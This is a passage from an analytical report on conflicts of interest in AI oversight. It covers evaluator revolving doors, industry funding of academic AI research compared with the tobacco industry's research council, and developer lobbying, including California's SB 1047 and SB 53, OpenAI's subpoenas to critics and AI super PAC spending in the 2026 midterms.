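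The results for SEC lawyers are the most favourable to the revolving door. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. Lawyers who left for a firm at the 75th percentile for this work had won 28% higher damages, and been 7.4% more likely to charge the chief executive, than those who left for a firm with a typical amount of it. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were neither softer nor tougher than the rest.

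Some outcomes were weaker, however, when a lawyer who later joined one of these specialist firms was based in Washington, close to senior officials, or when the firm had many former SEC staff. Contacts may have mattered more to those employers than skill in court. deHaan and colleagues also could not see the investigations that the SEC dropped before filing charges, where a favour would be easiest to hide. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) still described the research on departing SEC staff as inconclusive.

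Differences in who did the hiring help reconcile the studies. The SEC lawyers joined firms that defend companies. Tough enforcement does not hurt those firms and may even bring them clients. The credit analysts joined the companies they had rated, which benefited directly from generous ratings. An AI evaluator who assesses Anthropic while hoping to work there is closer to the analysts.

Developers hire evaluators for their skill at finding faults in models, and a report that exposes a serious fault demonstrates that skill. An evaluator who hopes for a job with a developer could therefore run better tests, but also word the same report more gently. Leniency is most likely in decisions that outsiders never see, such as whether to contest a redaction or pursue an awkward lead.

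### Waiting periods, share sales and higher pay

A cooling-off period restricts what someone may do for a set time after leaving a post. When the SEC's former enforcement chief Robert Khuzami joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not appear before the SEC on behalf of the firm's clients for a year. He could still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes, as POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* pointed out.

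Such a rule limits the use of old contacts, but it does little to stop someone going easy on a future employer. Evaluators would need to restrict moves to developers, for instance by agreeing that nobody who leads an assessment of a developer will work there for a year afterwards. OpenAI has included cool-off periods in its protocols for embedded assessors. But a developer has more reason to worry about an assessor who might take its secrets to a rival than about one who hopes to join its own staff, so evaluators need their own rules.

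Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their results do not by themselves justify restricting the jobs staff can take after they leave. Able people may turn down a post that rules out their best next job, and those who accept may work less hard. Kempf's estimate suggests that this loss of effort could be considerable.

A long ban on moving between these jobs could be especially harmful in AI. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's post in 2025 put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. By that estimate, someone who had to wait a year in a job paying $200,000 would give up $350,000. They might also lose touch with the newest models, which would make them less useful to any employer. Evaluators and public testing bodies recruit from the same small group of experts, so a long ban could leave them with staff who cannot find important problems.

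Demand for experts who move between developers, funders and evaluators will probably grow as regulation increases. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* found that US firms appointed 10.3 to 28.9% more former regulators, relative to the average, after a one-standard-deviation rise in regulation. Firms may want to understand the rules, influence them or both.

Higher pay would let evaluators and governments keep more staff without forbidding anyone to leave. Patent examiners typically earned between $75,000 and $104,000 after two years, at 2024 rates, while a new patent attorney could make $160,000. A government could close a gap of that size, but few governments will match $550,000. Higher pay would also do less to keep people like Carlsmith, who wanted work that only a developer could offer.

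An evaluator keeps more expertise by requiring staff to sell their shares in developers than by banning job moves, because the experts can stay. Former Anthropic employees cannot sell until the restrictions on their shares expire, but in the meantime an evaluator could hire them and keep them off assessments of Anthropic. Requiring safety staff inside a developer to give up their shares is harder. Carlsmith noted that unless the company made up the difference in cash, safety work would pay less than work on making models more capable, and some good researchers would choose the better-paid job.

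The most promising combination is probably to bar people who led an assessment of a developer from joining that developer for one year, and to require them to sell any shares in companies they assess. Lead evaluators could still take jobs at other developers, so this would put off fewer people than a general ban. Neither rule would address a shared outlook. To do that, an evaluator could include people from outside the AI safety community in each assessment, such as accident investigators from other industries, and let them publish their disagreements.

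## How industry money and computing power shape university research

Universities are an obvious source of experts who work for neither a developer nor an evaluator. Many senior academics have tenure, a permanent appointment that makes it hard to dismiss them for unwelcome findings. But academics still need money, computing power and access to models, and companies supply much of all three. Academic capture is industry influence over which questions researchers ask, what they publish or which of them get heard, and it can happen without anyone falsifying a result.

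### Influence without false results

Suppose 100 researchers study whether chatbots harm their users. Half run short laboratory experiments, which find harm 10% of the time. The other half follow users for a year and find harm 50% of the time. If each researcher completes one study a year, 30 of the 100 studies find harm. A company then gives the laboratory researchers enough money to run three studies a year each. They now produce 150 studies, of which 15 find harm, while the other researchers still find harm in 25 of their 50. The share of studies that find harm has fallen from 30% to 20%, although every researcher reported honestly and none changed their methods.

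In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) warn of a selection effect in which companies support scientists whose topics and methods already suit them. A company may cause this unintentionally, simply by preferring experiments that are quick and cheap. The effect can also grow over time, because a well-funded laboratory trains more students, who tend to use its methods and later review other people's papers.

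Computing power and model access can also shape what researchers study. A researcher with free use of a company's newest model can study it closely, while a colleague without that access may have to choose another question.

Joint appointments put company employees on academic faculties. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) gives the example of the Vector Institute in Toronto, which gets about a third of its money from industry. Its faculty has included a Google vice president and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia. The institute has said little about the ethical problems of the companies that fund it, though Abdalla and Abdalla accept that the funding may not be the reason. Academics who write papers with company scientists may also have to accept the company's review process. Leaked documents show that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult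 its policy and public relations staff about research on certain topics.

Companies can also influence which academics policymakers listen to. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, once cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it. Sometimes academics omit these ties themselves. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an article by 17 authors that called for more evidence before governments passed far-reaching AI rules. Five of the 17 had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. A legislator's assistant might not have recognised them, though specialists probably did.

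### The Council for Tobacco Research

The best-documented case of an industry shaping academic research began in 1954, when studies had started to link smoking with lung cancer. John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm, persuaded US cigarette companies that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. The companies set up a body that later became the Council for Tobacco Research. They promised in advertisements in 448 newspapers that experts "disinterested in the cigarette industry" would judge research proposals on their merit.

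Distinguished scientists served on the council's expert board, and by 1993 the council had awarded more than $223 million in research grants. But Abdalla and Abdalla recount that most of its money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. A study of the basic biology of cancer might be excellent science but posed little threat to a cigarette company if it never mentioned cigarettes. The grants also helped the companies in court. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the council supported.

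Documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson later revealed a second way to get money from the council. Lawyers for the major companies awarded "special project" grants that bypassed the expert board, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994). Ernest Pepples, Brown & Williamson's top lawyer, wrote in 1978 that these projects were meant to find scientists and doctors who might testify in lawsuits or before legislatures. Some recipients studied other possible causes of smokers' heart disease and lung cancer. After the council turned down Henry Rothschild of Louisiana State University in 1981, the lawyers funded his research on genetic and environmental factors in lung cancer, and he later testified for the industry before Congress. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a medical journal's analysis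 of the documents, concluded that scientific merit played little role in the choice of outside projects.

Rothschild told the newspaper that he did not think anyone had restricted his findings, and said, "There was no quid pro quo." He may well have been right, since the lawyers did not need to tell scientists what to find if they could pick people whose views they already knew.

Another recipient, Carl Seltzer, pointed out that the council also paid for research that went against the companies' interests. In 1977 Pepples was "somewhat jarred" to learn that it had funded tests in which scientists injected mice with condensed tobacco smoke. But he also saw an advantage in having research done outside the companies. If a company's own scientists found something damaging, he wrote, their work could become "the smoking pistol in a lawsuit". An industry fund can therefore support critical research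 chosen by honest experts and still serve the industry's legal strategy.

A legal settlement dissolved the tobacco companies' research council in 1998, and in 2006 a US court barred the companies from re-creating it, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*. Outsiders had waited about 40 years for documents showing how the lawyers chose projects. No comparable documents have emerged about AI companies' grants to universities, and Abdalla and Abdalla, who compare technology companies with tobacco companies, say they cannot prove that technology companies intend to influence academics. AI also has large benefits that cigarettes lack, so a company has many ordinary reasons to fund research on it. But the council could always point to its long list of published papers, so the tobacco case suggests also asking an AI company that funds academics who made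 the final choice of projects and which proposals they rejected.

### Faculty ties and the move of talent to industry

Abdalla and Abdalla looked for ties between 14 technology companies and 267 computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. From published CVs and websites, they could establish the funding history of 149 people. Of these, 77 (52%) had received grants or awards directly from one of the companies. Among the 33 who had published a paper on AI ethics since 2015, 19 (58%) had received such funding, and 32 (97%) had ties to the companies when student fellowships and past jobs were also counted.

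The 97% figure does not distinguish a professor who once had a summer internship at Intel from one whose laboratory depends on Google. The figures also don't suggest that companies singled out ethicists, because 48 of the 83 faculty who worked on any kind of AI had direct funding, which is also 58%. The four universities are among the richest in the field, so the results may not apply elsewhere. They do show that in 2020 a student at one of these departments would have struggled to find an AI ethics supervisor who had never taken a technology company's money in any form.

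In 2023, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson described in the journal *Science* how far talent and computing power had moved to industry. Their figures are now history, but they show how quickly the balance changed:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities who joined companies | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
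| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Leading results on 20 benchmarks that came from companies, alone or with universities | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

Companies were also hiring eight times as many AI faculty as in 2006. In 2021 their image recognition models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones. Thompson told MIT Sloan that the study showed academics were being "priced out".

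These numbers don't measure bias, but they suggest why even a professor with no industry grants might be cautious about criticising the industry. If most of her students hope to work for a handful of companies, a public quarrel with one of these firms could hurt their prospects and make it harder for her to recruit new students.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Industry funding appears less widespread when measured by papers instead of people. Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed the funding acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, technology companies funded about 10% of the papers, while public or non-profit bodies funded 51%. The industry share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022.

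This is compatible with Abdalla and Abdalla's results. They count a professor who won one Google award in twenty years as tied to industry, but Gnewuch and colleagues would not count her publicly funded papers as company-funded. The 10% figure is also a minimum, because it includes only funding that authors acknowledged, and the database did not cover NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Company-funded papers also had disproportionate influence. About 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none.

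Far more papers list company employees as authors than list company grants. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. Nearly 28% had at least one author with a company affiliation, and in 2024 the share was more than a third. They count every company affiliation as a conflict of interest. Readers can see these affiliations on a paper's first page, but a grant from three years ago may not be mentioned at all.

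Bak-Coleman and colleagues looked for such hidden ties in a neighbouring field, social media research. They checked 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently been funded by, worked for or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. In 49% of the articles, at least one author had a tie within the journal's disclosure period, but only 20% disclosed any tie. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had one.

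They found a similar pattern among editors and reviewers. Academic editors with recent ties to the companies handled about a third of the articles that had an academic editor, and none of the published articles mentioned these ties. About 30% of the reviewers who agreed to be named also had recent ties. The researchers estimate that only one article in five had no industry ties among its authors, editors and reviewers, though they had to assume that anonymous reviewers resembled the few named ones.

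Some of these ties are slight. The most common was co-writing a paper with a company's employee, and a tie to Microsoft counted even if the article was only about Twitter. The result is about social media research rather than AI research, but it is still relevant because three of the four companies also build AI models, and academics in both fields depend on companies for access to what they study.

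### Which topics get studied

The articles with industry ties were also unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cannot tell whether the companies changed what researchers studied or supported researchers already interested in users' mistakes. In either case, more of the published work would focus on users than on the platforms.

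*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research from five companies and six US universities. The study identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies concentrated on training models to behave as intended and on testing them before release, while the universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. The study also used keywords to search all the papers for risks that appear once people use a product, such as misinformation, medical errors and manipulation. About 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with these risks. None of the papers the study found on AI's effects on behaviour covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

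Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap partly to commercial incentives and partly to a philosophy that emphasises unlikely but catastrophic dangers. Companies have little reason to publish evidence that their products are addictive. But the difference between 4% and 6% is small, which suggests that universities also have their own reasons for neglecting these risks.

Cost is one reason researchers may favour computational work over studies of people. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a purely computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. Grant calls for work on technical safety can also discourage researchers who would study users from applying. Examples include an OpenAI programme and the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute, so a public funder can tilt research in the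 same direction as a company.

Safety research has grown quickly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 AI safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the papers accepted at the conferences it covered, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Safety overtook ethics that year, while research on racial harm stayed mostly in three specialist ethics venues. The count does not include funding, so it cannot show whether donors, companies or much more capable models caused the growth.

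Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism and catastrophic risk have merged into a single community, helped by "large infusions of capital". Online forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions help to sustain it. CITP adds that the community's members work across technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives them a continuing say in debates about AI. On this account, money shapes research well before anyone applies for a grant, because a student who learns about AI from the forums and enters a prize competition may arrive at university with a research question already chosen.

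This influence comes more from donors and peers than from industry, but the distinction is becoming harder to draw. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists about $400 million in AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and forecasts $1 billion in 2026. These totals cover more than the research grants that *Who Funds the Watchdogs* tried to estimate. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls a frontier developer, gave nothing to the field in 2025, but the bulletin forecasts $250 million in 2026. That would make it one of the largest funders of AI safety in its first year of giving to the field.

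Some of this money never reaches universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish their own work without entering academia. They avoid slow journals, which is understandable for people who expect human-level AI within a few years, but they may also avoid editors and reviewers who don't share their assumptions.

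### What defenders of industry funding reply

Companies sometimes support people who criticise their products. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, documented gender and racial bias in commercial face recognition systems, including Microsoft's. But two years later Gebru said that Google, her next employer, had fired her over a paper about the risks of large language models, though Google maintained that she had resigned. Gebru was an employee in both cases, and a company has less control over a tenured professor. As the tobacco council's mouse experiments show, a few critical grants prove little about a funder. Better evidence would be the share of a company's grants that goes to questions whose answers could reduce its sales, and whether it funds the same researchers again after a damaging result.

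Defenders of industry funding can argue that independent academics have biases too. A professor may pursue fashionable topics because they attract citations, or build a reputation by attacking companies. Some critics take money from rivals of the companies they criticise. Google once dismissed research by the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, on the grounds that Google's competitor Oracle had funded the group. Abdalla and Abdalla found this ironic, since Google was accepting that a funder's interests can distort research. The answer to these biases is a mix of funders with different interests, but few public or charitable funders can currently match what a large company offers.

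Some research cannot be done without the companies, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Only they have the records of how people use their chatbots, and a study of emotional dependence without those records may miss the most affected users. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that academics who want to do good work often have to accept a conflict of interest to get access. If all universities refused such access, their researchers would look more independent but know less. This is a good reason to accept access, but it does not justify concealing it. It also strengthens the case for finding another way to give academics what they need.

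### Public computing, unrestricted gifts and disclosure

Canada has tried to supply academics with computing power through a national platform. Demand for AI chips on the platform grew 25-fold in about a decade, and Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in 2023 that the platform could meet only 20% of that demand. By 2023, a US government task force had proposed a public research cloud. Some universities have bought their own machines. Princeton University's *AI at Princeton* (2024) mentions a system with 300 Nvidia H100 chips, which were among the most powerful then available.

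A system of that size can run and modify open-weight models, which anyone can download, and that is enough for a good deal of safety research. It is much too small to train a model like those of the frontier developers. No amount of computing power can give a researcher access to an unreleased model or a company's usage records. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson thought universities should have enough capacity to audit companies' models or build alternatives in the public interest, whatever the universities' overall share of AI research. By that standard, public computing has probably helped most with work that academics could already do on a smaller scale.

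Strauss and colleagues want companies to open their usage data to outsiders in stages. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Both companies and researchers would need legal protection to take part. Access to this data would help the study of addiction or manipulation more than extra chips would, but it requires companies to agree or a law to compel them.

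An unrestricted gift, which a company gives a laboratory without naming a project, leaves the researcher free to choose the question. This is better than a grant for work the company has approved, but the researcher may still hope for another gift. Gifts are also harder for outsiders to trace. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared editors' CVs with public records, they could find only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. With records this poor, it is hard to test whether researchers with unrestricted gifts ask tougher questions than those with project grants.

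Better disclosure would help, and conferences could easily improve theirs. As of early 2025, the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main language processing conferences, did not require authors to state their conflicts of interest. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that journals require the same authors to do so, and suggest adding a short statement or checkbox to the submission form.

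That would cost almost nothing, but the social media study suggests that it might reveal fewer than half of the ties. The journals in that study already had disclosure rules, and compliance did not clearly improve over time. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), an earlier paper led by Bak-Coleman, found authors who acknowledged company funding and declared no competing interests in the same article. It suggests that many researchers don't think their ties affect their work, so dishonesty may not be the main cause of non-disclosure.

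Conferences could check authors' statements if companies published complete lists of the academics they support, including those who receive gifts or free computing. Meta's research blog already names more than a thousand people who have received its funding or fellowships. Recipients can publish lists too. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology groups its donors by amount given in its *Funding Policy*, which shows at least $10 million from Open Philanthropy, at least $1 million from Google's charitable arm and at least $200,000 from the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. Public funders could use such lists to find researchers without industry ties and pay them to study questions that companies don't.

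## How developers influence laws and standards

Developers can influence lawmakers through papers and testimony, the main methods academics use. They can also meet lawmakers privately, comment on drafts and hire lobbyists, and some of their executives now finance election campaigns. Critics disagree about whether this influence mainly weakens the rules or turns them against smaller rivals.

### What experts and news reports can establish

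In early 2024 Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, most of them in the US and none employed by a developer of general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, as an important channel of industry influence. They named advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management in nine. An executive at a US think tank said that companies' voluntary safety policies in effect set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where officials tend to lose because the companies know more and can produce more statistics.

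Experts like these can describe dealings that leave no public record. But Wei and colleagues did not choose them at random, and showed them a table of possible channels before asking which mattered most. This may have prompted some answers. Even a perfect sample could not establish what a law would have contained without the lobbying. The figure of 15 out of 17 shows that concern about agenda-setting was widespread among the experts, but it does not measure how much agenda-setting changed any rule. Similarly, Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry hired 85% of the people who lobbied on AI in Washington in 2023, but this does not measure the lobbyists' influence, because legislators can listen to them and still vote the other way.

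In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted the ways companies influence oversight into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They drew 25 of the articles from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and 75 from Reuters coverage around three AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The most common argument against regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

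The counts depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. Two people also read each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled the differences by discussion. Many instances involved companies breaking or stretching existing privacy, copyright or labour law, which is not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense unless it leads to weaker rules or enforcement. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their list is most useful as a guide to what an investigator should look for. News reports also miss the most effective lobbying, because a clause that lobbyists keep out of a draft seldom makes the news.

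Formal comments to US agencies leave a fuller record. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law. One would expect the opposite if companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, as Wagner described in environmental rule-making. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. Only one of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed raised information overload.

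This result is reassuring about one channel, but Tran and colleagues excluded reports attached to comments, where a company might put most of its technical material. They also counted what commenters cited without testing whether officials acted on it. They mention another study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. If comments often change little, a company may do better to approach officials before they write a draft.

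### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Comparing drafts of a particular rule with what companies asked for gives stronger evidence. California has the best-documented example.

In February 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Encode and two other advocacy groups sponsored it, so safety campaigners had access to its author from the start. In July, Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if the legislature amended it. It mainly wanted the state to penalise companies for catastrophes they caused, not for inadequate precautions beforehand. It also opposed creating a new state agency to oversee frontier models. In August an Assembly committee largely granted both requests. Wiener said the changes addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. Anthropic then wrote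 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

OpenAI, Google and Meta still objected to SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill could drive talent out of California. The legislature passed the bill anyway, with a requirement for yearly outside audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He said it singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

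Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report favoured transparency and third-party assessment. Wiener then expanded SB 53, a milder bill that relied mainly on disclosure. In July the bill still required audits, though not until 2030, but the version Newsom signed in September 2025 did not require them at all. OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. The final law granted only a small part of this, by allowing the state to accept equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and noted that it would formalise practices that leading developers already followed.

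### Applying the capture test

If the public interest favoured outside audits, their disappearance clearly meets the second requirement of Carpenter and Moss's test, a shift away from the public interest. Without an auditor, the public mostly has to rely on a developer's own account of whether it follows its safety policy. But a defender of the final law could reply that few people were qualified to do such audits and that no settled method existed. This argument is stronger against audits in 2026 than against audits in 2030, because the field would have had four more years to develop.

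The third requirement, that the industry deliberately and effectively brought about the shift, is the hardest to meet. The industry had fought SB 1047, but Wiener might have given up the audits to win over Governor Newsom, who had already vetoed that bill. In that case, the companies' influence depends on why Newsom vetoed it. Their objections may have persuaded him, or he may have reached the same view himself. California's lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on and what it spent, but not what its lobbyists said.

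The evidence that a company changed the text is much stronger for the August 2024 amendments. Anthropic asked for specific changes in writing, the legislature made most of them within weeks, and the bill's author acknowledged the connection. Anthropic influenced the bill, but this falls short of capture. The company argued, reasonably, that the state did not yet know which precautions worked and could end up enforcing the wrong ones. The weakened bill was also vetoed, so it never became law.

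The European record suggests a similar pattern but supports less precise conclusions. An expert told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing threshold for stricter duties. Cédric O, a former minister who co-founded the French developer Mistral, helped the company by lobbying for an exemption. Birhane and colleagues write that the code of practice for general-purpose models, which followed in 2025, became weaker at each stage of drafting, until protections for human rights were optional. They note that industry took part in the drafting, but do not trace the weakening to any company's request. Meta refused to sign even the final version, so the drafters had not given every company what it wanted.

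### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Companies can also weaken oversight by making it harder to criticise them. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, to several non-profits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy delivered one to his home in August, while Encode was campaigning for SB 53. The subpoena demanded his private communications about the bill, among other things.

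OpenAI said the subpoenas concerned its legal dispute with Elon Musk, who had sued to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional company. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the brief raised reasonable questions about who was funding Encode and whether it was working with Musk. He added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Calvin replied that Musk had no role in Encode.

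A company in a lawsuit may reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying for a brief filed against it. That explains OpenAI's request for information about Encode's dealings with Musk much better than its request for Encode's communications about a state bill. It also does little to explain why OpenAI asked the Midas Project, a small watchdog that had taken no part in the lawsuit, for information about its funding and its work on the restructuring. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that insurers then refused to cover it. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

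The subpoenas evidently did not stop Encode's campaign, since SB 53 became law a few weeks later. They may have had more effect on groups that have stayed silent. A non-profit with three employees might drop a plan to criticise OpenAI after seeing what happened to Midas, whether or not OpenAI intended this.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

Four of the experts interviewed in early 2024 considered donations and gifts an important channel of influence, and another expected them to become one. By 2026, two networks of super PACs were spending heavily on congressional elections. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The figures below come mainly from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White, and from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South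 Carolina*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Spending on races | $37.6 million | $23.3 million |
| Largest known backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, at least $25 million together | Anthropic, $40 million, not for use in elections |
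| Contest over Alex Bores in New York | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Anthropic gave its $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit behind the second network, and restricted it to public education and policy work. The restriction probably matters less than it appears to, because a non-profit that receives money for one purpose can spend more of its other donors' money on another. Anthropic's staff also gave directly to the Public First super PAC. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, the super PAC had raised $4.91 million by the end of September. At least $3.1 million of that came from five people who work at Anthropic, including $1 million from Dario Amodei.

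Public First's network campaigns for AI companies to be more open, but it discloses less about its own funding than its opponent, Leading the Future, does. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million. Anthropic had given only $20 million by then, and the non-profit does not have to name the sources of the rest. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that Leading the Future's main super PAC names all its donors. Leading the Future also has an affiliated non-profit that can keep its donors secret, but it relies on that group much less in elections.

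The largest contest was the June congressional primary in New York's 12th District. Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on AI safety, lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had helped to defeat Bores, but the winner did not oppose his policy. Public First had spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future supporting Bores.

In November, the industry's preferred candidate also lost in the competitive race where it had spent the most. Two super PACs in the Leading the Future network had spent $4.8 million on the candidate, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future still had over $20 million after the election. Campaign finance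 observers told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

Election results don't fully measure what this money achieves. A legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores might decide not to write an AI bill, and no one would record it as a victory for the industry. The threat of such spending is probably weaker after November. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that this is true of the cryptocurrency super PACs on which Leading the Future modelled itself, because much of their power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of them and about half of the main crypto network's spending went on losing candidates.

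### The charge that safety rules favour incumbents

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups.

A large AI company may gain from a safety law that raises its own costs, because the law can burden smaller competitors more. Suppose that compliance costs every developer $10 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion pays 0.1% of it, while a newcomer with $50 million pays 20%. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies to AI an old account of how such laws pass, known as "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction, and bootleggers profited from them. In AI, the Baptists would be safety campaigners, who can be completely sincere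 and still persuade lawmakers to see the problem in a way that lets an established company profit. *Law Proofing the Future* adds that lawmakers who legislate in haste are more likely to produce rules of this kind.

Several facts fit the charge. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models, which is the kind of barrier Stigler expected industries to seek. Anthropic now goes beyond calling for transparency and says governments should ultimately be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. It also wants tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs. Both measures would directly hurt its Chinese competitors. Some donors to safety groups, such as Jaan Tallinn, also invested in Anthropic.

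A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company can influence laws more subtly by asking lawmakers to make its existing practices mandatory. The company then has little new to pay for, while its competitors have to catch up. SB 53 resembles such a law because Anthropic had already published the kind of safety policy it requires.

Anthropic's defenders reply that the laws it has supported exempt the companies it is accused of wanting to exclude. Amodei pointed out in answer to Sacks that the heaviest duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In the example above, the smallest company under those duties would pay 2% of its revenue, not 20%. An economist told Wei and colleagues that worries about legal barriers to entry do not apply to training runs that cost a billion dollars, because the cost of computing power already keeps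 most newcomers out.

Only three of the 17 interviews discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, while most of the experts worried about rules that were too weak. But an expert in one of those three discounted the danger partly because developers had not yet turned their models into successful businesses, which is no longer true of Anthropic.

### What each charge predicts

In California, developers including Anthropic asked for duties that were fewer, later or harder to enforce, as we would expect if developers mainly weaken oversight. Wei and colleagues also cite reports that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The evidence is mixed on the stronger claim that developers usually get what they want. OpenAI, Google and Meta got the California veto they wanted in 2024, but a year later the state passed a law that still binds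 them. NOTUS reports that attempts to limit state AI laws failed twice in Congress in 2025 because members of both parties opposed them. Supporters of such limits had more success with President Trump, who later signed an executive order against state AI laws.

In California, Anthropic pushed for a less strict text than legislators proposed and supported exemptions for small companies, the opposite of what it should do if it uses safety rules to exclude rivals. If the rules had that effect, other large developers should also welcome them, since they could afford them just as easily, but OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047. Anthropic does support rules that cost it little, but a company that sincerely believed in its own safety practices would do the same, so this doesn't show whether its motive is commercial or principled.

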